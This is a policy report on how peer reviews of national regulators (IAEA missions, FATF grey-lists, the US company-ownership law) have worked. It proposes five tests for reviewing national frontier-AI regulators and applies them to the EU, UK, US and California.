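A review can have four kinds of effect. The government may act on a finding, for instance by writing a procedure the reviewers asked for. Parliament may pass a new law. The regulator may change its behaviour, for instance by inspecting more often or fining companies that it used to warn. Finally, accidents or crimes may become rarer. Reviewers can check a procedure or a statute quickly, but a change in a regulator's behaviour takes years to show, and a change in harm may be impossible to measure. Most published figures therefore measure whether governments acted on the findings.

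Even a real improvement after a review does not prove that the review caused it, because the regime might have improved anyway. The usual remedy is to compare the country with similar countries that had no review, but this is difficult when governments choose whether and when to host one. A government that invites foreign experts often already wants to reform. Compulsory schemes have a related problem. ICAO selects countries for audit partly on the basis of their past results, and a country with an unusually bad score is likely to do better next time whatever the auditors do.

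Reforms may also have been under way before the reviewers arrived. The IAEA's procedure makes this likely, because the host regulator lists its own shortcomings and drafts a plan to correct them before the mission. If the team then recommends items from that plan, the regulator can carry out its own plan and record a success for the review. The review may still speed up a reform it did not inspire, since a regulator may need a foreign report to persuade its finance ministry to pay for more staff. Similarly, the IMF's 2010 assessment of the American financial system largely agreed with the views of the American authorities, so a later reform in line with its advice would be weak evidence of the IMF's influence.

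Governments also tend to address easy findings first. A regulator can rewrite a staff manual in a month, while a new inspection law may take a decade. If each counts as one finding, the share of findings addressed soon after a review will exaggerate how much has changed.

Randomly choosing which countries or plants to review would solve most of these problems, because those reviewed and those left out would otherwise differ only by chance. Yukiya Amano's rejected plan for random reactor reviews would incidentally have made it possible to compare two such groups.

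### High success rates in nuclear reviews

The IAEA's best-known figure comes from its OSART missions to nuclear power plants. At 35 follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018, its teams judged that the plants had resolved, or were making progress on, more than 95% of the findings. This shows that plant operators take the reviews seriously, but it doesn't measure how much safer the plants became, and it covers operators rather than regulators. An operator can usually change a maintenance procedure itself, while a regulator often needs a minister or a parliament to act, as Japan's regulator did when the 2007 mission asked for freer inspections.

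The figure also combines completed work with work in progress, and covers only plants that hosted a follow-up. The IAEA's own teams assessed the results of its advice. Above all, the figure lacks a comparison group. Well-run plants constantly find and fix faults, and the IAEA does not report how many of the same faults similar plants corrected without a mission.

Follow-up missions to regulators produce similar rates. In the United States, the 2014 IRRS team closed 91% of the recommendations and suggestions from 2010, including 95% of the suggestions but only one of the two recommendations. Two recommendations are too few to establish a pattern, but this case shows that closing many minor findings can produce a high overall rate. The rate also depends on what the follow-up team accepts as a solution. The 2014 team accepted speeches and a policy statement in place of a change in American law.

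Reviewers who ask for little will tend to record a high success rate. Japan's parliament, for example, could have satisfied the 2007 team's only formal finding on NISA's independence without moving NISA out of the energy ministry. The success rate also excludes countries that never request a follow-up.

### FATF's lists and laws against terrorist financing

FATF provides better evidence because it evaluates most of the world against one standard and publicly lists only some countries, so researchers can compare what listed and unlisted countries did. In the most influential study, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), political scientist Julia Morse argued that FATF's lists significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime.

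The law certainly changed quickly. In a talk about her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse said that fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001. Governments passed many more after the attacks of 11 September, but most had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had a strong law. FATF began its present system of lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had a strong law.

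Morse then compared the countries on the lists with the rest:

| | Countries that FATF listed | Countries that FATF did not list |
|---|---|---|
| Had a strong law in 2009 | 0% | About 20% |
| Probability of a strong law after 60 months | Almost 100% | About 25% |

Countries that the Financial Action Task Force listed were eight times more likely than unlisted ones to adopt a strong law. Germany and Brazil, which were unlisted, were slower to adopt one than some listed countries.

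A prior wish to reform cannot easily explain this result. FATF listed the countries with the weakest regimes, and judging by their records, these countries were likely to pass good laws later than the others. A general legal duty cannot explain the timing either, because the UN Security Council had ordered every state in September 2001 to criminalize terrorist financing, more than eight years before the lists began.

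The comparison still does not isolate the effect of publicity, because a listed country also has to report regularly to FATF on its progress with a plan, and it normally has to complete the plan to leave the list. If the plan requires a law on terrorist financing, adopting one is part of what the country normally has to do to get off the list. Morse's figures therefore measure the effect of the whole procedure on the governments it puts under most pressure. They do not estimate the effect of an ordinary FATF evaluation, still less that of a review without any list. Most of the unlisted countries, which also belonged to the FATF system, had no strong law after five years.

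### Do the lists drive money away?

Morse attributes the effect to what she calls market enforcement. FATF has no power to punish a country, but international banks use its lists to judge risk. They check payments to a listed country more closely, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. Local banks then lose business and press their government to satisfy FATF. According to Morse, the countries where cross-border banking mattered most were the fastest to comply.

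She gives the Philippines as an example. International lending to its banks changed little when FATF first put the country on the grey list, but fell sharply after FATF threatened it with a more serious listing. Companies that handle the wages Filipinos send home from abroad became important advocates of reform. Turkey also lost lending, but FATF had threatened to suspend its membership as well, so it is hard to tell which threat persuaded the government.

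To test the explanation across countries, Morse used quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of international deposits and lending. In simplified form, her model was:

log(bank liabilities) = country effect + time trend + β × listed + economic controls

"Listed" is 1 in any quarter when a country is on a FATF list and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as the size of their banks, and the controls account for changes in inflation, growth, debt and other conditions. The estimate of β was −0.157. Because the outcome is a logarithm, listing was associated with a fall of about 15% (e to the power of −0.157 is about 0.85).

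The political scientists Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance repeated the analysis in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020). They obtained the same estimate but found that it rested on a small part of the data. The model discarded every quarter in which a country lacked a figure for even one of the controls, which reduced the number of listed countries from 47 to ten. For some of those ten, the only quarters left were during the listing, so the model could not compare the country's banks before and after it was listed.

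They then removed the controls, which let them use the discarded quarters:

| Version of the model | Listed countries | Observations | Estimate of β | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with controls | 10 | 656 | −0.157 | Yes |
| Same countries, no controls | 10 | 656 | −0.148 | Yes |
| All countries, no controls | 47 | 2,680 | −0.029 | No |

Removing the controls hardly changed the result for the original ten countries, but adding the missing countries almost eliminated it. Case-Ruchala and Nance concluded that the choice of countries had produced the effect. They also found no significant effect on portfolio investment, meaning foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which investors can sell more quickly than they can exit other investments.

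This is a serious criticism of the 15% figure, though it does not prove that listing has no financial cost. The analysis of all countries does not control for differences in their economic conditions, and controls that made little difference for ten countries might matter more for 47. The two researchers later addressed this by estimating the missing values, and again found no significant effect. They also extended the data to listings up to 2020, using a method suited to countries that join a list at different times, and found no significant change in bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

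However, those later estimates are imprecise. For quarterly bank liabilities, the central estimate was a fall of about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%. This interval includes Morse's original estimate. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a large one.

### New evidence from the Inter-American Development Bank

A more recent working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), supports Morse's side of the dispute. It examined 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, using official statistics on capital and currency flows combined with records of messages between banks.

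They expected banks to react before the formal listing, because news of a bad evaluation can spread in advance. So they tested both how far flows departed from normal in the few quarters around a listing and whether flows dropped suddenly when FATF published its decision. For the first test, an algorithm chose the controls from a long list of economic indicators, keeping those that predicted either the flows or the listing.

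Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that inflows of money fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the time FATF listed a country. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published the listing. Outflows changed less, and less consistently. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after FATF removed a country from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

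The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. This may partly explain the earlier disagreement, since an average over all listed countries can hide losses in the most exposed ones. Earlier research on payment messages, which Lagarda and Verastegui summarize, also found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change consistently.

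The fall in bank inflows was not statistically significant when the model included only country and time effects. It became significant, and larger, as Lagarda and Verastegui added controls, reaching 2.1% to 2.3% of quarterly GDP in the fullest versions. The result therefore depends heavily on whether those controls were the right ones. They attribute much of the gain in precision to American interest rates, but their equations already control for anything that affects all countries in the same quarter, so adding those rates should not have improved it. The time controls they used may have been looser than those in the equations.

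The sudden drop at publication is more persuasive, although the data are quarterly, so other bad news from the same three months could have contributed. Grey-listing probably reduces the money flowing into some vulnerable economies, but the evidence does not support a single figure for all of them. It also gives no reason to think a rich country with large banks of its own would suffer in the same way.

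### A threat can work if officials believe in it

The financial dispute matters less for national regulation than it first appears. Case-Ruchala and Nance did not challenge Morse's finding that listed countries changed their laws faster, only her explanation of why. Governments may reform because they expect a listing to be expensive, whether or not it is.

A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were critical because they created fear of financial harm. Asked for an example of such harm, he replied, "It's simply believed." Interviews with people who advise banks give some reason to doubt that the fear is justified. A compliance chief told Case-Ruchala and Nance that banks consult many lists besides FATF's, including American, British, European and UN ones. Specialist firms also sell banks detailed information about individual customers, and a list of whole countries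 is crude by comparison. Banks must show regulators that their screening software includes FATF's list, but they can give it little weight.

A review body can change national laws with little effort as long as governments believe that being listed will hurt them. That belief could weaken if they noticed that listed countries had suffered little, and a new review body would not start with that reputation. FATF had been evaluating its members for about a decade before it first published a list of uncooperative countries in 2000. By 2006 it had removed every country from that list, and it then suspended the listing process, largely because the IMF and the World Bank had criticized it.

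When banks do react, they may also hurt people who are not responsible for a government's failings. Morse reports that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank would do business with Nauru or Vanuatu. She notes that banks withdrew for several reasons, including the cost of other financial rules, so FATF's lists are only partly to blame.

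### The United States and the owners of its companies

Unlike developing countries, the United States had no strong reason to fear a listing, and its record on company ownership shows how a powerful country responds to criticism from its peers. For decades, a person could form a company in most American states without telling the authorities who owned it, so criminals could open bank accounts and buy property in the company's name. FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating on this subject in 2006 and again in December 2016, when it judged that the country lacked the necessary rules and was getting poor results.

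Congress acted slowly. Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill on company ownership in 2008, two years after the first bad rating, but similar bills failed for more than a decade. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. It required most small companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury.

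FATF clearly had some influence on the law. In the act, Congress listed compliance with international standards against money laundering among its reasons for requiring the reports, along with national security and the needs of the police. Congress also faced other pressures. The leak of the Panama Papers in 2016 had drawn public attention to anonymous companies. American banks, which since 2018 had been obliged to identify the owners of their corporate customers themselves, wanted the government to share the burden. FATF's criticism probably helped to keep the subject under discussion and gave supporters a respectable argument. It was not enough by itself, since Congress had ignored much the same criticism for nearly 15 years.

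Companies began to report in January 2024. A few months later, FATF raised the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant on the relevant Recommendation. By the usual measure, the review succeeded because reviewers identified a gap, Congress closed it and the rating improved.

The success lasted about a year. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted American owners and every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, which left well under 1% of the companies originally covered. The administration presented the change as relief for small businesses. Congress had not repealed the act, so a reviewer who read only the statute would still have found a broad duty to report.

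The regime that FATF rated in 2024 therefore no longer existed a year later. FATF adopted its next evaluation of the United States in October 2026 but had not published it as of November, so its verdict on the narrower rule was not public. The assessors had to decide, among other things, how much credit to give for the information that banks still collect from their customers.

FATF may still have some influence over large members. American officials spent years preparing answers to its criticism, and the law might have come later without it. But no foreign bank can realistically stay away from the United States, so FATF could not use the threat that had worked on the Philippines. The US government took 15 years to accept the reviewers' advice, then undid most of the result with one administrative rule and faced no visible international penalty at the time.

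### From laws to results

The evidence is weakest on whether reviews change practice or reduce harm. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet banks often fail to check their customers as the law requires. Documents leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank showed its staff helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed banks and law firms doing business with corrupt officials and organized criminals. In field experiments, banks also failed to screen suspicious customers properly. Nershi notes that wealthy countries were among the worst offenders.

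These failures show that a count of new laws is a poor measure of what a review has achieved. The laws may still have had some effect, because banks might have behaved even worse without them. ICAO's audit scores show a similar but smaller gap, having risen more for rules and training than for inspection and enforcement.

Harm is even harder to measure. Morse found that countries suffered fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after they adopted comprehensive laws on terrorist financing. She described this as only a correlation, since a government worried enough to pass such a law has probably also given its police and intelligence services more money. Money laundering is harder to measure than terrorist attacks because launderers hide their work, and no one has reliable figures on how much money they handle or whether the amount has fallen.

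Lagarda and Verastegui also do not claim that grey-listing reduces crime. Their figures cover formal banking, and they warn that some of the missing money may have moved to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies, where it is harder for the authorities to trace. Recorded payments could therefore fall while undetected laundering increases.

FATF has paid more attention to how much criminal money governments freeze and confiscate. This is a better test of a regulator's work than the text of a law, but it can mislead. A country may confiscate more because its police have improved or because it has more crime, and a country that succeeds in keeping criminal money out will have little to confiscate.

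## What standard could national AI safety regimes be reviewed against?

FATF assessors and IAEA reviewers start from a text that governments have already agreed on. Governments have no such text for AI safety regimes. Most well-known international documents on AI set out what companies should do, so reviewers who relied on them would judge developers instead of the state.

A standard for reviewing national regimes has to meet three conditions. It must place requirements on states, such as having a regulator with certain powers. It must be specific enough for a state to fail, which rules out phrases such as "promote trustworthy AI". And the governments under review must accept it, or they can dismiss a bad finding as a foreign opinion. The second and third conditions are hard to meet together, because governments agree most readily to requirements that none of them can fail.

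### Existing texts

| Text | Who has to act | Could a state fail it? | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments, and organizations that build or use AI | Hardly, because the wording is so general | More than 40 governments, including the United States |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023) and reporting framework (2025) | Companies and other developers | No | The G7 governments, and developers that choose to report |
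| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies | No | 16 companies at first, more later |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Mainly companies, with some duties for member states | Only an EU member | The European Union |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Companies | No | Companies that choose to sign |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Any organization that provides or uses AI | No | Organizations that seek certification |

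Of the existing standards, the OECD AI Principles come closest to being widely accepted. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from them. Five of the ten OECD principles are recommendations to governments, such as investing in research, preparing workers for change and cooperating internationally. But a government can follow all five without having a regulator, let alone one that can inspect a developer.

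The Hiroshima code lists 11 actions for developers, including testing models before release and reporting incidents. Under its reporting framework, companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their replies, but governments do not report. In Seoul, companies promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Chinese companies have signed a separate safety pledge organized by an industry alliance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Reviewers could turn such promises into questions about the state, such as whether any authority checks that a developer has set its risk limits, and what that authority can do when a model exceeds one.

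Certifiers use ISO/IEC 42001 to audit how an organization manages AI. Nuclear reviews offer a precedent for including management, since in 2007 the IAEA also assessed Japan's regulator against GS-R-3, a standard on management systems. But GS-R-3 covered the work of regulators, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 would cover only an AI regulator's own use of AI.

The EU AI Act is far more specific. It applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models (those usable for many tasks) on the EU market, wherever the companies are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. It also requires member states to set up competent authorities and give them enough resources, so reviewers could check whether an EU country has done so. But the United States and China are very unlikely to accept another jurisdiction's law as the standard for reviewing their own regimes.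 The act is more useful as a source of wording, because it describes in detail what a regulator may demand from the developer of a powerful model.

### An academic framework for scoring governments

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a country's whole "policy portfolio", meaning its laws, strategies, guidance, budgets and institutions on a fixed date, instead of its best-known law. The framework was designed with the EU and seven countries in mind: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

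| Category | What evaluators look for | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | Safety standards, audits, human oversight, containment, long-term resilience | 5 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | Capable institutions, clear rules, enforcement, money and staff | 6 |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | Coverage of every stage of development and every major risk, and a process for updating rules | 5 |
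| User rights | Fairness, explanations, privacy, accountability | 4 |
| Socioeconomic impact | Public benefit, innovation, growth, equity, trust | 5 |

Each criterion contains one or more sub-criteria. For each of these, an evaluator gives a score from 1, when a search finds no relevant provision, to 5, when the provisions are detailed and say who must do what. Every score needs a citation to the legal text. If the evaluator cannot tell whether a provision exists, the item is "not scorable" and drops out of the average. The overall score is a weighted sum:

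Overall score = sum of (category weight × criterion weight × sub-criterion weight × score)

By default, the five categories have equal weight, as do the criteria within a category and the sub-criteria within a criterion. This looks neutral but has odd results for a safety review:

| Sub-criterion | Calculation | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and authority of the regulator | 20% × 1/6 × 1/4 | 0.83% |
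| Security and self-sufficiency of the AI supply chain | 20% × 1/5 × 1/2 | 2% |
| A detailed implementation plan | 20% × 1/6 × 1 | 3.33% |

A government could raise its regulator from the lowest to the highest score for independence and authority and gain only 0.03 points on the five-point scale. It would gain four times as much from an equally large improvement in its implementation plan. Prabhakar and colleagues allow other weights if evaluators declare them in advance, and they advise readers to begin with the category results. But independence and authority share a single score, so a powerful regulator inside an industry ministry could score the same as an independent one without powers.

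The framework has not yet produced a ranking of countries. Prabhakar and colleagues give only one worked example, on legal force. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each score 5 because they are binding legislation, while Singapore's guidance for companies scores 2 because it is voluntary. Prabhakar and colleagues say the immediate next task is for several evaluators to apply the framework to complete portfolios. They also stress that a high score would show good design on paper, not enforcement or greater safety.

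A peer review could still borrow much of the method. Evaluators list every law they will use before scoring begins, so they cannot add a favourable one later. They score separately, calculate how much they agree, and only then discuss their differences. They also keep the original scores on record, so readers can see which questions they disagreed on.

The World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, has assessed more countries but disclosed less about each. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions, with a project co-lead from the University of Cambridge. The group used public information up to 31 August 2026 to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators. It found that 16 countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only seven had them for resources and implementation, and six for reporting incidents and near misses. ICAO's auditors found a similar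 gap between rules and practice in aviation. The group said its results should not be read as a judgment or ranking of any country, so they are useful background but cannot be a basis for findings.

### Five tests adapted from nuclear safety

GS-R-1, the IAEA standard behind the 2007 review of Japan, is a better starting point because it states what a regulator must be able to do. Paragraph 2.6 lists 14 powers, four of which apply to frontier AI with small changes. Paragraph 2.2 provides a fifth test.

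| Test | Nuclear requirement | Version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Operators must supply any necessary information, "even if this information is proprietary" | The regulator can compel a developer to hand over test results, incident records and other relevant documents |
| Entry | The regulator can enter a site at any time to inspect it | The regulator can enter offices and data centres and examine the model itself |
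| Suspension | The regulator can suspend or revoke an authorization | The regulator can order a developer to stop releasing or using a dangerous model |
| Publication | The regulator can independently tell the public its decisions, its opinions and the reasons for them | The same |
| Independence | The regulator is effectively independent of bodies that promote or operate nuclear technology | The regulator is effectively independent of bodies that promote or develop AI |

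Two of these tests had to be changed in substance to apply to AI instead of nuclear plants. A regulator can shut down a nuclear plant by suspending its licence, because the plant cannot run without one. Most countries do not license AI models, so the AI version requires that the regulator have the power to order a stop. The entry test covers access to the model as well as the building, because an inspector learns little from looking at the machines in a data centre.

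A regime meets a test if the law gives a public body the power in question and the body can use it to control severe risks from the most capable models. It partly meets the test if the power covers only some of the relevant companies, models or situations. The results below apply the tests strictly. Each is marked as a reading because it is an interpretation of the law that no government or review body has endorsed.

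| Test | European Union | United Kingdom | United States, federal | United States, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reading: met | Reading: not met | Reading: not met | Reading: partly met |
| Entry | Reading: partly met | Reading: not met | Reading: not met | Reading: not met |
| Suspension | Reading: partly met | Reading: not met | Reading: not met | Reading: not met |
| Publication | Reading: partly met | Reading: partly met | Reading: partly met | Reading: partly met |
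| Independence | Reading: not met | Reading: not met | Reading: not met | Reading: met |

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the four. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a provider and fine it for an incomplete or misleading reply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement. The AI Office can also evaluate the model if the reply is not enough or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

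The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation. This access can exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. For a software product, this is close to a right of entry. But the Commission must first issue a decision with a time limit, so the provider has warning.

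Powers to enter premises are less complete. Amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They give the AI Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" when it supervises certain AI systems, as the Institute's *Article 75a* shows. Under EU product law, such authorities can normally enter business premises and inspect them unannounced. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reported a draft that gave the AI Office access to operators' premises, documents, employees and data. These powers cover AI systems, which are products built on models, but not every model as such.

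Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the act. Both provisions refer to the market and neither expressly covers training or internal use, so they only partly meet the suspension test.

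Publication and independence are weaker because the AI Office has no separate legal existence. The act defines it as a function of the Commission, and its officials cannot issue an opinion against the Commission's wishes. The Commission can speak publicly without the consent of national governments, though it must protect business secrets. But it also runs InvestAI, which aims to attract €200 billion of investment in AI. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, the rules require it to consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but they contain no similar safeguard against the Commission's own interest in the industry's success.

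An IAEA team accepted a comparable arrangement in Japan in 2007, and reviewers who took the same view would pass the EU. A standard for AI should therefore specify what would show that a regulator is not independent, such as regulation and promotion sharing a minister or commissioner, or staff rotating between the two.

A full review of the EU would have to examine national authorities as well as EU institutions. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid model in which the Commission and the member states share enforcement. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* states that the AI Office has no exclusive authority over AI systems used in law enforcement, border control or the courts.

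### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has no comprehensive AI statute, and as of August 2026 its policy still relied on existing regulators, as Prabhakar and colleagues report. These regulators are supposed to apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. The AI Security Institute has the relevant expertise but no statutory power to demand a document, enter a laboratory or stop a release. It publishes research and test results but only partly meets the publication test. It fails the independence test because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for expanding the AI industry.

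A more generous reviewer could give Britain credit for its data protection regulator. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the regulator demand information, inspect premises and order a company to stop processing personal data. It is also independent of the department that promotes AI. But it can use these powers only to protect personal data, not because a model might help someone attack a power grid. Britain therefore either fails three tests or partly meets them, depending on whether reviewers count powers that parliament granted for another purpose.

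The American federal government once came closer to meeting the information test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes requirements for companies to notify the government of frontier training runs and share their safety test results. These requirements rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues found no comprehensive federal AI statute by August 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal counterpart of Britain's institute, publishes evaluations of models, but it tests American models by agreement with their developers. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose task is to promote American business.

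Federal agencies have general powers that might apply to frontier developers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can compel companies to answer questions about their business practices. The ban on foreigners using Anthropic's newest models shows that the federal government can also restrict access to a model. But neither is the same as having a safety regulator with a defined power to stop a dangerous system.

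State law goes further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not give the office a general right to demand other documents, a right to enter premises or the power to halt a model. From 2027, the office is due to publish anonymized summaries of incidents. California meets the independence test because the office's task is to prepare for disasters, not to promote AI. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

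The four results don't give a simple ranking. The EU's regulator has the most power but lacks independence, while California's has little power but is independent. A single total would hide these differences, so reviewers should report the five tests separately.

The results also show how hard it would be to get countries to accept the standard. On a strict reading, Britain and the American federal government meet none of the five tests in full, and neither is likely to endorse a standard that would show this. Dropping the entry and suspension tests would make agreement easier, but a country could then pass the review without being able to stop a dangerous model. A better compromise would let each country choose which agency holds the powers, as GS-R-1 did.

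### From powers to practice

FATF assessors score a country's laws and their results separately. AI reviewers would likewise need to ask, for each test, both whether a regulator has the power to act and whether it uses that power well.

| Test | Effectiveness question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the regulator learn of dangerous test results in time to act? | Dated requests and replies; a comparison of developers' reports with incidents that became public in other ways |
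| Entry | Can its staff find something the developer did not report? | Records of past evaluations; the qualifications of those who carried them out; faults they discovered themselves |
| Suspension | How quickly could it stop a model in an emergency? | Past orders, and the time from first warning to decision; if there are none, the results of an exercise |
| Publication | Does it publish findings that embarrass the government or a leading company? | Drafts compared with published versions; delays; requests from ministers for changes |
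| Independence | Has it ever put safety first when this harmed the industry? | Case files on disputed decisions; later jobs of senior staff; changes to its budget after unpopular decisions |

Most of this evidence is in government files, so the reviewers would need the host's cooperation, but some could come from outside government. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models to complain that a model's provider has broken the AI Act (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Reviewers could choose a sample of complaints and follow each from arrival to decision, which would teach them more than reading a description of the procedure.

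The EU's record is still too short to rate. The AI Office's new enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. FATF would count a lack of evidence against the country, while Prabhakar and colleagues would call the item not scorable. Reviewers of AI regimes could combine the two rules by recording "no evidence yet" for a power that is only months old, and a failure when a regulator has held a power for years but cannot show that it has used or rehearsed it.

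### Would a standard freeze an immature science?

Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls on a leading AI conference to require that others be able to reproduce claims about the safety of frontier models, which suggests that the field does not yet consistently require this. If governments wrote today's tests into an international standard, regulators might go on using them after they stopped working, and countries that had just passed a review would have little reason to change.

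A standard based on a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. Belfield proposed that an international agency certify national regimes built around a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and that uncertified countries lose the right to import advanced chips. The usual threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute is a useful measure because a government can measure it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. But a few months after Belfield's proposal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed that further training of an existing model could produce strong reasoning. A developer can therefore make a model more dangerous without another enormous training run. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time and acknowledged that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his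 plan. The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold.

A standard can also avoid going out of date by grading institutions instead of techniques. None of the five tests mentions a threshold, a benchmark or a type of model. A regulator needs to be able to demand the results of safety tests whichever ones are in use, just as a nuclear inspector needs to be able to enter a plant whatever its reactor design. The five tests would have made sense in 2023 and would probably still make sense if companies changed how they build AI.

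This only partly answers the objection, because a regulator could pass all five tests and still ask developers the wrong questions. In 2007, for example, Japan's nuclear regulator had no binding rules for severe accidents. An AI standard would therefore need to require regulators to learn, for instance by reviewing their technical rules at fixed intervals and after every serious incident. Prabhakar and colleagues include a similar criterion, which rewards a defined process for updating policy rather than the use of any particular technical term.

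Governments could put technical advice in a separate annex that experts revise every year, drawing on material such as the Network's guidance on testing models. A state would then fail the review for lacking a required power or process, but not for using a newer test than the one in the annex. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the regulator had good reasons for its choice, so the review team would need people who understand model evaluations as well as law.

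## Could the network of AI safety institutes run the reviews?

The member institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science employ many of the people best able to tell whether a regulator understands a model's test results. But the network could not run reviews of national regimes in its present form, because its members have never agreed to examine one another's laws and most of the institutes have no power over developers or the ministries that write the rules. A few willing governments could still try a small review with the institutes' help, at little cost.

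### What the Network does

Governments agreed to form the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the governments' statement aimed to speed up the science of AI safety but set no specific goals or mechanisms. Experts from the members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list had not changed by November 2026. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

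The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name. The UK government presented this as a renewed focus on measurement and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The United States had already removed "safety" from the name of its institute. In May 2026 it renamed the consortium of outside organizations that works with the institute, whose tasks now include promoting American AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

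Much of the Network's practical work is joint testing. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Testers in a later exercise, which covered ten languages, found that safeguards tended to be weaker outside English and that people still needed to check automated judges' grades. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a third exercise, on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than how well particular agents performed.

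The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met again in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It explains how to define what a test measures, choose an existing test, bring out a model's best performance and record the results. It covers only tests that software can grade, and it doesn't explain how to interpret the results, probe a model's safeguards, test agents or find out whether a model helps people do harm. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

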